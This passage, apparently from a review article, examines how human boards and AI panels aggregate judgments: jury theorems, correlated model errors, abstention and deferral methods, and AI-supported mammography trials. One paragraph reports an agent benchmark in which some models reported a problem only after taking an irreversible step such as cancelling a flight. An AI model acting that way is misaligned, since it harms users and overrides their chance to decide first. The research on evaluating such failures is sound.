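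Even so, mostly truthful messages would let a board count its members' opinions before deciding whether to overrule an AI. Breitmoser and Valasek's committees had no outside advisor, so their experiment does not show whether people would act on such a count. If people overreact to what they have just learned, an AI that gives its advice after the discussion might still sway them too much.

People can correct well for bias in advice when they know what the bias is. *Information transfer and aggregation in an uninformed committee* (Plott and Llewellyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which a committee of five voted on spending for two public goods after hearing two experts. The experts knew the relevant facts but had no vote, and the committee knew their biases, which were opposed. The experts did not tell the truth, but the committee decided as if it knew the facts because its members allowed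 for each expert's bias. The members did not all want the same outcome, so this was not a common-interest vote. Users of an AI system rarely know its bias so clearly or have a second system that errs in the opposite direction.

### AI advice to individuals

Experiments with AI advisors have mostly measured how individuals, rather than groups, change their answers after seeing the advice. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people don't know how good the AI is. Their 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed who was honest in five transcripts, then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them. The experimenters had selected these guesses so that one, two or three of the five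 were right. Half the participants learned how many were right before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score disclosed | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 points | +0.4 | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | −2 | +2 | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | +10 | +10 | 25% | 23% |

(The changes compare people's final answers with their own first answers. Only the loss of 5 points and the gains of 10 are statistically significant.)

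With the score hidden, people switched about equally often whatever the AI's quality. On average they expected it to be right 60% of the time, which was correct only for the best version. Disclosing the score made them switch less often to the two weaker versions and removed the loss. The evidence for the weakest AI is less clear than the table suggests, because final accuracy was almost the same with the score hidden (26%) and disclosed (25%), and the people who learned the score had started from a lower level. For the AI that was right 40% of the time, final accuracy was significantly higher with the score disclosed (44%) than hidden (38%).

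Participants also relied too little on the best AI. Their own first answers were right about 37% of the time on those transcripts, and accepting all of the AI's picks would have raised their accuracy to 60%. They ended up at 46% to 48%, even when they knew the AI's score.

The Edinburgh volunteers made the opposite mistake, although they too knew exactly how accurate their advice was. Disclosing an advisor's accuracy can correct a wrong belief about the advisor, which was the problem in the lie-detection study, but not a wrong belief about how much a group gains by pooling its own evidence. Printing an AI's accuracy next to each recommendation may protect a hospital's doctors from a poor system, but the board may still follow a fairly good one too often.

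Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave individuals advice from one, three or five AI advisors at a time. Across two studies, 348 people recruited on a crowdsourcing platform predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They answered once alone, read each advisor's prediction and reasons, and answered again. The advisors were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases. A language model wrote their explanations.

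People were more accurate with three advisors than with one, but five were no better than three. If the advisors' errors were independent, the majority of three would be right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. However, the advisors were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so the last two probably added less than that. When the advisors largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting advisor weakened the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. Giving the advisors a more human manner made them seem more useful in some tasks but didn't make people conform more on average.

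In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a dissenting opinion made people more careful. A hospital that runs several AI systems could therefore do harm by showing its doctors only the majority's recommendation, which hides any dissent.

### From one advised person to a board

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared using an AI as an advisor with giving it a vote. In the procedure they favor, one person and the AI judge a case independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The result always matches a majority vote of the two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

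To test the procedure, Berger and colleagues used more than 41,000 judgments from ten earlier datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of fake videos. They paired people who had judged the same cases without AI advice and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided, so the groups never met. The procedure was more accurate than a person with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy, while the procedure improved it by 3 points. The procedure did worse than people with explained advice in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

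The earlier board, with accuracies of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.65, shows the benefit of independent votes. If its strongest member is an AI, a single doctor at 0.65 who hears the AI's recommendation can do no better than follow it, for an accuracy of 70%, unless she can tell which recommendations to distrust. Adding a second doctor and having all three vote independently raises accuracy to 74.1%, but takes up the second doctor's time. In the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker.

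The people in these datasets resisted advice far more than the Edinburgh volunteers did. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they changed their answer 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. In the cases the AI got wrong, the independent procedure was therefore about 12 points less accurate than advice, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that mainly fears harm from the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer doctors who are slow to change their minds.

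None of the three AI studies had people vote together after hearing the advice, and their results for individuals do not carry over directly to a board. To see why, apply the rates at which Berger and colleagues' participants changed their answers to doctors with an accuracy of 0.65 and an AI with an accuracy of 0.7, assuming that all errors are independent:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
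| One doctor | 0.650 | 0.694 |
| Board of seven | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Board of fifteen | 0.887 | 0.861 |

Each doctor becomes more accurate by the same amount in every row. For the board of seven, that improvement outweighs the harm from doctors copying the same mistakes, but for the board of fifteen it does not. Testing the doctors one at a time would show that the AI helps them, but would not show that it makes the larger board worse. At the rates of copying seen in Edinburgh, advice would lower the accuracy of both boards, to about 0.71 and 0.70.

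Real doctors may fall somewhere between the two. The Edinburgh volunteers had only a color and a percentage to go on, while a pathologist who has studied the slides has reasons for her opinion and may give it up less easily. A hospital could measure this by recording each doctor's opinion before and after the AI's recommendation appears. It would need to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, because the harm to a large board comes from doctors abandoning a correct opinion together.

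## Panels of AI models: theorems and measurements

A hospital that doubts one AI system could consult several and pass on only the majority's recommendation. If nine systems are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, Condorcet's formula shows that the majority is right 90% of the time. But AI models tend to make errors on the same cases.

### How many votes a panel is worth

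Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992) extended the jury theorem to voters whose errors are correlated. As Karge explains, Boland and his coauthors used the copying model described earlier, while Ladha limited the average correlation between pairs of voters, whatever its cause. The error correlation between two models, written ρ, is 0 if their mistakes coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always coincide.

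Correlation makes the number of correct votes vary more from case to case. With $N$ voters, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(N-1)\rho$, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). Dividing the size of the panel by this factor gives its effective number of votes,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of one model that attempts a math problem eight times. If the correlation between attempts, ρ, is 0.3, the eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes. More attempts cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. The paper found that telling the model to use a different strategy on each attempt did not work as a remedy.

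Two panels with the same effective number of votes can still differ in accuracy. Suppose each has nine models that are right 70% of the time overall. For the first panel, half the cases are easy, and each model is right on those with probability 0.9. On the other half, each model guesses. For the second panel, each model is right with probability 0.8 on four-fifths of the cases and 0.3 on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Within each type of case, errors are independent.

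The correlation is 0.19 on both panels, so each is equivalent to 3.6 independent votes, but the majority is right 75% of the time on the first panel and 80% on the second. Adding models would not help either panel. The first would still perform at chance on half its cases, and the second would be wrong more often on the misleading cases.

### Measured panels

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main task, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority view counted as correct. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates as the models but voted independently, allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

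| Task | Best single model | Majority of nine | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication or contradiction | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the first task, the average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, an error rate of one in eleven. Independent judges would have been wrong on about one unanimous pair in 5,000.

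For six of the nine models, removing that model alone raised the panel's accuracy on this task. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 percentage points. That model's accuracy was average for the panel, but its mistakes closely matched those of two other models. The cutoffs in the theory of abstention depend only on accuracy, so they would not have identified it. A panel member of average accuracy may still need to abstain if its errors duplicate those of other members. Weighting votes by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

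The sample was chosen to include many pairs on which people disagree, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. That can't explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on the fourth task, where the answers are clearer. People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six votes.

Several of Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated between models from the same developer as between models from different developers.

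These three models still reached 93.3% by majority. Five small open models, with 2.8 effective votes, reached 70.5%. Adding the small models to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the three models' 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three. A less accurate model can help a strong panel if it makes different mistakes, but a hospital would have to test this on its own kind of case.

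A panel's performance depends heavily on how many wrong answers are available. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Math problems with open answers are much more favorable to panels, because models that make different mistakes arrive at different numbers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that four models from different developers agreed on a wrong answer in only 0.4% of problems from one math benchmark, compared with 14.3% of questions on a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. A choice between two treatments is the least favorable case, since any two models that are wrong must agree.

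### Choosing how many approvals to require

A panel that checks computer programs can accept a faulty program or reject a sound one. Majority rule treats these mistakes alike, although the first may be much more harmful. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study panels that accept a case if at least a set number of models approve it. Their theory allows errors to be more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

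In a small example, three models each approve 80% of sound programs and 25% of faulty ones. Half of all programs are faulty, and accepting a faulty one is three times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The models' errors are independent on sound programs. On faulty programs, their errors are either independent or identical (all three models approve the same faulty programs).

| Approvals required | Sound programs rejected | Faulty accepted, independent errors | Faulty accepted, identical errors | Cost, independent | Cost, identical |
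|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 57.8% | 25% | 1.74 | 0.76 |
| Two | 10.4% | 15.6% | 25% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Three | 48.8% | 1.6% | 25% | 0.53 | 1.24 |

(The cost is the share of sound programs rejected plus three times the share of faulty ones accepted.)

The panel should require all three approvals if the models' errors are independent, but one approval is enough if the models miss the same faults. In that case, requiring more approvals catches no additional faults and only causes the panel to reject sound programs.

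Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to math problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested different thresholds on the other half. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 under majority rule. Choosing the threshold based on the loss assigned to each outcome, while assuming independence, reduced the average to 52.50. Taking correlation into account as well reduced it to 50.77.

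About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering the costs. Correlation mattered less on average, though it changed the recommended threshold in 41% of cases. It is unclear how much of the last step's improvement came from differences in correlation between good and bad cases, because Li and Hai's test compares modeling correlation with ignoring it. Among open models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones.

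Their correlations describe an underlying tendency to err and run higher than the error correlations above. In their model, even an infinitely large majority of models with accuracy $p$ is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p$ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single model. Asking one model three times achieved almost nothing, because its repeated answers were nearly perfectly correlated.

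### Karge's theorem: agents that learn when to abstain

Weak members of a panel can abstain only if they find out that they are weak. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proves a jury theorem for agents that learn how accurate they are through practice. Each agent has a fixed accuracy $p_i$, which it does not know. It works through $T-1$ practice cases, learns after each one whether its answer was correct, and then decides whether to vote on case $T$.

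The agent represents its belief about its own accuracy as a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible accuracies from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. If both start at 1, every accuracy is equally plausible at first. Each correct answer adds one to α and each wrong answer adds one to β. The agent's confidence is the probability, according to this curve, that its accuracy exceeds a critical level, usually one half. It votes only if its confidence is above a threshold τ. For example, after three correct answers and two wrong ones, α is 4, β is 3 and the confidence is 0.66, so the agent votes if τ is 0.5 and abstains if τ is 0.75.

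Let $v_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ ends up voting. If the correct option has a positive expected lead, the theorem guarantees that it wins with probability at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,v_i\bigr)^2}{2\sum_i \bigl[(T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\bigr]}\right).$$

The sum in the numerator is that expected lead. Karge also proves that the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the group grows, if average accuracy stays above one half by some margin and the threshold leaves every competent agent a reasonable chance of voting.

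In Karge's simulations, half the agents had an accuracy of 0.35 and half 0.75, and each had 19 practice cases. At a threshold of 0.5, an agent that started with α and β equal to 1 voted if it got at least ten cases right. The stronger agents passed this test 99% of the time and the weaker ones 9%. With 50 agents, letting those that failed abstain raised the group's accuracy from about 73% to about 99%. Abstention also helped when agents started with beliefs opposite to their true ability. However, very strict thresholds did harm. At 0.95, an agent needed 14 correct answers out of 19, which even the stronger agents reached only two thirds of the time.

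### Testing the theorem

For those 50 agents, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 17%. The guarantee also gets weaker with more practice, because $T$ appears in the denominator, even though the agents' estimates of their own competence improve. This happens because the proof counts every practice case as a further source of uncertainty about the final vote. Under Karge's assumptions, the final votes are independent, so applying Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound for sums of independent quantities) directly to them guarantees an accuracy of about 75%.

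The result for large groups doesn't show that abstention helps either. It assumes that the average accuracy of all agents, including those who abstain, is above one half. Karge notes that earlier work already proved that if everyone in such a group votes, a simple majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The benefit of abstention appears in groups of limited size, such as those in the simulations.

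A critical level of one half screens out only agents that are worse than chance. Because of the swing voter's curse, agents that are better than chance but much weaker than their colleagues should sometimes abstain too. On the board with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, each weaker member votes about 81% of the time after 19 practice cases, and almost always after a few hundred. The board's accuracy then approaches 0.792, but it would be 0.90 if both weaker members abstained. More practice can't close this gap, because the weaker members correctly learn that they are better than chance and so keep voting.

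The framework allows a higher critical level, but no fixed level suits every board. The right level depends on the other members' accuracy, and Karge's agents see only their own records. An agent that learns it is right only 35% of the time could do better than abstain, because the group could reverse that agent's vote and the reversed vote would be right 65% of the time.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem for AI panels. Each agent's record measures its average accuracy, not its accuracy on the case at hand. On the earlier panel where one case in five was misleading, every model would have an accuracy of 0.7, pass the test and vote, but on the misleading cases their majority would be right only 10% of the time. Learning its average accuracy prevents a weak model from voting, but a good model would still vote on the cases it usually gets wrong.

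The agents also need truthful feedback on whether each practice answer was correct. A tumor board learns how a patient fared on one treatment, often years later, but never how the same patient would have fared on the other. If a hospital instead treated the board's decisions as the correct answers, a model would gain confidence by making the same mistakes as the doctors. Updating the model could also change its accuracy and make its record out of date. Karge's simulations involve no language models, and the paper leaves tests with language models and with correlated agents to future work.

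### What a divided panel tells the user

An AI panel that gives advice can show its users every vote or only the majority's answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, study how often users who see every vote will see disagreement. They consider $K$ independent advisers, each with accuracy $p$, and call dissent visible if at least two advisers are on each side. With $q = 1-p$, its probability is

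$$1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p).$$

As a panel of $K$ advisers grows, visible dissent and a correct majority both become almost certain, but at different rates. If each adviser is right with probability $p$ and wrong with probability $q$, the probability of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like $p^K$, and the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{pq})^K$. The two rates are equal when $p = 4q$, or an accuracy of 0.8, and below that visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. With advisers at 0.7, this first happens on a panel of fourteen, where users see dissent 95.3% of the time and the majority is right 93.8% of the time. Even at an accuracy of 0.9, twenty advisers visibly disagree on 61% of questions, although their majority is almost never wrong.

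Nothing changes abruptly for the user at an accuracy of 0.8, and Sasahara and colleagues do not offer that figure as a rule for how many advisers to consult. For a decision about a particular patient, the size of the majority matters more. If the two options were equally likely at the start, a lead of $m$ votes gives odds of $(p/q)^m$ that the majority is right. If each adviser's accuracy is $p = 0.7$, so that $q = 0.3$, the majority is right 84.5% of the time after an 8 to 6 split, 96.7% after 9 to 5, and 99.4% after 10 to 4. An 8 to 6 split is exactly as informative as two advisers who agree, because the other twelve votes cancel.

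The size of the panel's majority can determine whether it should give a recommendation. Suppose fifteen doctors vote independently and are each right 65% of the time. Without advice, their majority is right 88.7% of the time. If they would all follow the panel's recommendation, the panel should withhold it after an 8 to 6 split, when its accuracy is only 84.5%, even though its overall accuracy is 93.8%. After a 9 to 5 split, it should give its recommendation. This assumes that the cases that divide the panel are no harder than usual for the doctors. If they are harder, the doctors' accuracy without advice also falls, and a recommendation based on a narrow majority may still be worth giving.

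Users who see only the majority's answer can't tell an 8 to 6 split from a unanimous vote. But showing them all fourteen opinions may lead them to take ordinary disagreement as a sign that the system has failed. Tsuchiya and Baba found that wide disagreement among AI advisors confused people. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing three displays, which they have not yet tested on users: separate verdicts, verdicts with the margin and an estimate of confidence, and a single answer with the full vote available on request. They also advise keeping a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk.

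Any confidence estimate should be based on how often the panel has been right at each vote margin. In Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, correlated advisers split less often than independent ones, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right because they can all be wrong together. According to the formula, a unanimous vote of nine advisers who are each right 70% of the time is almost certain to be right, but Kohli's unanimous panels were wrong about 9% of the time.

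### Answering only above a margin

A system can also apply a margin rule automatically and give no answer when too few votes agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, tested such rules by asking one model the same question many times. In one experiment, a small Llama model extracted heart measurements from 500 hospital reports. As the required agreement rose, the share of given answers that were correct increased from 70% to 93% for mitral valve leakage, from 85% to 94% for mitral valve narrowing, and from 94% to 98% for the heart's pumping capacity. For a larger model on multiplication problems, the share rose from 61% to 88%.

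Stricter rules can never increase the number of correct answers given, because they only remove answers, some of which would have been right. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues plot these losses and call them "relatively modest". Two other studies give enough figures to calculate them. Liu's four models answered math problems only when they were unanimous. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) started with medical exam questions on which all eight answers from a small model already agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong on 13.4% of them.

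| Per 100 questions | Wrong answers without the rule | Wrong answers with it | Correct answers withheld | Accuracy of the withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, standard math problems | 4.4 | 0.4 | 11 | 73% |
| Liu, olympiad problems | 26.6 | 4.0 | 24 | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues, unanimous medical answers | 13.4 | 5.0 | 36 | 81% |

Somebody else must answer the withheld questions, and the final decisions become more accurate only if that person does better on them than the panel would have. The last column shows how accurate that person has to be. An expert who is right 60% of the time would be good enough on the olympiad problems, but a doctor would have to be right more than 81% of the time on the medical questions.

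Wang and colleagues studied questions on which a model's eight answers were unanimous, so a margin rule, which withholds a recommendation when the vote is close, could not catch any errors. On a harder test for medical experts, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers' method checks whether the eight answers rest on consistent reasons and whether the model keeps its answer after reading evidence against it. After reading this evidence, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones, so this second check provides some information but misses most mistakes.

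The method also guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that at most 15% of the answers it gives are wrong. Answering every unanimous question would have met that limit, with 13.4% of answers wrong. The rule still withheld answers to 45% of these questions, largely because it had too few test cases to establish with confidence that the limit would be met. With more cases from the same field, it answered nine in ten.

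### How well models abstain on their own

Individual models often do not abstain when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files or travel bookings. The model should act in one version of each task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. A model scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half right. Some models reported a problem only after taking an irreversible step, such as canceling a flight.

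Models can abstain both too rarely and too often. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests them on conflicting evidence from different media. People abstained on about 98% of the questions where the evidence truly conflicted, while no model abstained on more than 82%. The same models abstained too often when the evidence was sufficient. Raising or lowering the confidence threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

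More reasoning has had mixed effects. In that benchmark, asking models to reason step by step improved the timing of their abstentions in eight of ten cases. But *PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. In Kohli's experiment, step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation between the models' errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

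Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's skill at abstaining was largely unrelated to its skill at the tasks themselves. A hospital therefore can't assume that the most accurate system will also be the best at recognizing cases it should leave to others. It would have to test abstention separately, using both cases where the system should abstain and similar cases where it should answer.

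## Deployed systems and trials: AI that declines or hands over

An AI system can learn which cases to leave to people if it has records of how well those people do. Studies of such systems measure three things: the AI's accuracy on the cases it answers, the amount of work it saves, and the combined accuracy of the AI and the people across all cases. A system can raise its own accuracy by answering only easy cases, and it can save more work by handing over too few. Only the combined accuracy shows whether handing cases over led to better decisions.

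### Learning to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the first training method that provably leads to the best rule for deferring when a question has more than two possible answers. Their system has two parts. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle the case. If all mistakes are equally bad, the system should defer whenever

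$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M=Y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is what the AI knows about the case, $Y$ is the correct answer and $M$ is the expert's answer. The left side is the probability that the AI's best guess is right. The right side is the probability that the expert is right on cases that look like this one to the AI.

Older methods assigned the same penalty to every handover, which amounts to handing over whenever the AI's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. If an AI is 80% sure about a scan and the radiologist who would receive it is right on 90% of similar scans, the AI should hand it over. If the AI is only 60% sure about another scan but the radiologist is right on just 55% of scans like it, the AI should answer. A threshold of 70% gets both cases wrong. The expert may also have information that the AI lacks, such as what the patient said in the consulting room. The AI can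 allow for this using only a record of how often the expert was right.

Mozannar and Sontag train both parts at once by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. The system divides a total share of 1 among the options and picks the option with the largest share. If $s_y$ is the share on the correct answer and $s_\perp$ the share on deferring, the penalty for a training case is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[M=y]\,\log s_\perp.$$

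The second term counts only if the expert was right, so the system learns to defer where the expert tends to be right. With enough data, the shares become proportional to the probabilities that the rule compares. For example, if treatment A is right with probability 0.7, treatment B with probability 0.3 and the doctor with probability 0.8, the shares are 0.39 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.44 for deferring, so the system hands the case to the doctor.

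Training both parts together matters most when the classifier is too simple to handle every kind of case. Suppose a doctor is always right on 60% of patients and can only guess on the rest. A simple model that tries to fit everyone might be right 70% of the time in both groups. If it hands over the patients the doctor understands, the two together are right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time. A model that learns to concentrate on the other patients might be right on 90% of them, which raises the total to 96%. It would do badly on the doctor's patients, but it never has to judge them.

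Verma and Nalisnick (2022) improved the method's calibration in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, so that the estimated probabilities match observed frequencies more closely. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Who Should Predict?* that earlier training methods can miss a simple classifier and rejector that work well together, and gave an exact algorithm for finding such a pair. They prefer handing over to offering a second opinion because people rely too much on an AI when it is wrong, and a person with an AI's second opinion rarely does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

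*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the method to several possible recipients. Voting theory suggests that the obvious rule, picking whoever is most likely to be right, can waste information. On the earlier board with accuracies of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.65, a vote of all three doctors was more accurate than the best doctor alone. If a board will decide the case, the right-hand side of the rule should be the board's accuracy, as in the silence test for advisors.

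The method needs past decisions by the people who will receive the cases, along with the correct answers. Few hospitals have such records, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts in their test on chest X-rays. The method also assumes that experts decide a case the same way whether or not they know an AI has declined it.

### Mammography screening

Breast cancer screening suits this kind of system because radiologists read huge numbers of scans and very few show cancer. In many European programs, two radiologists read every scan independently. Early tests of deferral ran the AI on old scans and combined its answers with decisions radiologists had already made. In one of these tests, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the AI cleared the scans it classified as clearly normal and assisted radiologists with the rest. The combination detected 89.8% of cancers, compared with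 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the AI alone, and raised fewer false alarms than either. CoDoC, a Google system from the same period (2023), learned when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians.

Three large studies have since tested such arrangements in working screening programs:

| | Sweden | Spain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomized trial | Both methods used for the same women | Radiologists chose when to use the AI |
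| Women | 105,915 | 31,301 | 461,818 |
| Role of the AI | Sends each scan to one or two radiologists | Clears low-risk scans alone | Tags some scans as normal, warns about others, gives no prediction on the rest |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% instead of 2.0% | 14.8% more | 2.5% fewer (not significant) |
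| Reading workload | 44% less | 64% less | Not compared |

(The Swedish recall rates, from *Augmentation or erosion?*, cover the first 80,033 women.)

In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate risk score, and two read high-risk scans (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The AI also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the trial's 29% increase in detected cancers as the main randomized evidence in the field.

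The number of cancers detected does not show how many the arrangement missed, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got an all-clear.

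This is the best evidence so far that having an AI allocate cases can be at least as accurate as the arrangement it replaces. The gain in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates, applied to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made anyone ill.

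The trial also tested two changes at once for nine scans in ten, removing one of the two human readers and giving the other an AI advisor. The results do not show how much each change contributed, or whether one radiologist would have done as well on those scans without the AI's marks.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which AI declared low-risk scans normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists, with AI support, read the rest. Two radiologists also read all the scans in the usual way, so the trial could compare both methods on the same women. The AI arrangement found 15% more cancers with 64% less work, but recalls rose by almost 15%, so it failed the trial's test for recalls.

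All recalls in the AI arrangement came from scans the AI had passed on to radiologists, because it cleared the others. Radiologists must therefore have recalled more of these women than they would have under ordinary reading. They may have been responding to the AI's marks, or become more suspicious because they knew the AI had already removed the low-risk scans. Recalls rose in standard mammography but stayed stable in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

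*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in Germany that comes closest to an advisor with a confidence threshold. The system tagged 57% of scans as normal. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it displayed nothing until the radiologist had entered a verdict, then displayed a warning if that verdict was "normal". It gave no prediction on the rest, where it was not confident.

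The delayed warning resembles the arrangement in which voters record a view before hearing advice. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" tag on their scans, and 20 of these women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if no human had read the scans tagged normal, the program would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading.

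That calculation may understate how useful human readers could be, because the tag may have changed how they read the scans. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without a prediction. Among scans tagged normal, the program found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer and 2.3 when neither did. The two groups had only 20 and 25 cancers, so the difference could be chance. It could also reflect which scans radiologists chose to read with the viewer, or the tag may have made them less careful.

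The radiologists' freedom to choose is the study's main weakness. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000), but afterward it had slightly fewer (37.4 and 38.3). Another weakness is that more than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous.

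Ciurescu and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed the field. In studies without random assignment, AI increased detection by 22%, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 37%. In randomized and paired trials, the average increase was 13%, with an uncertainty range from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. The clearest gains therefore come from the studies most open to bias. The review ended before the Swedish results on interval cancers appeared.

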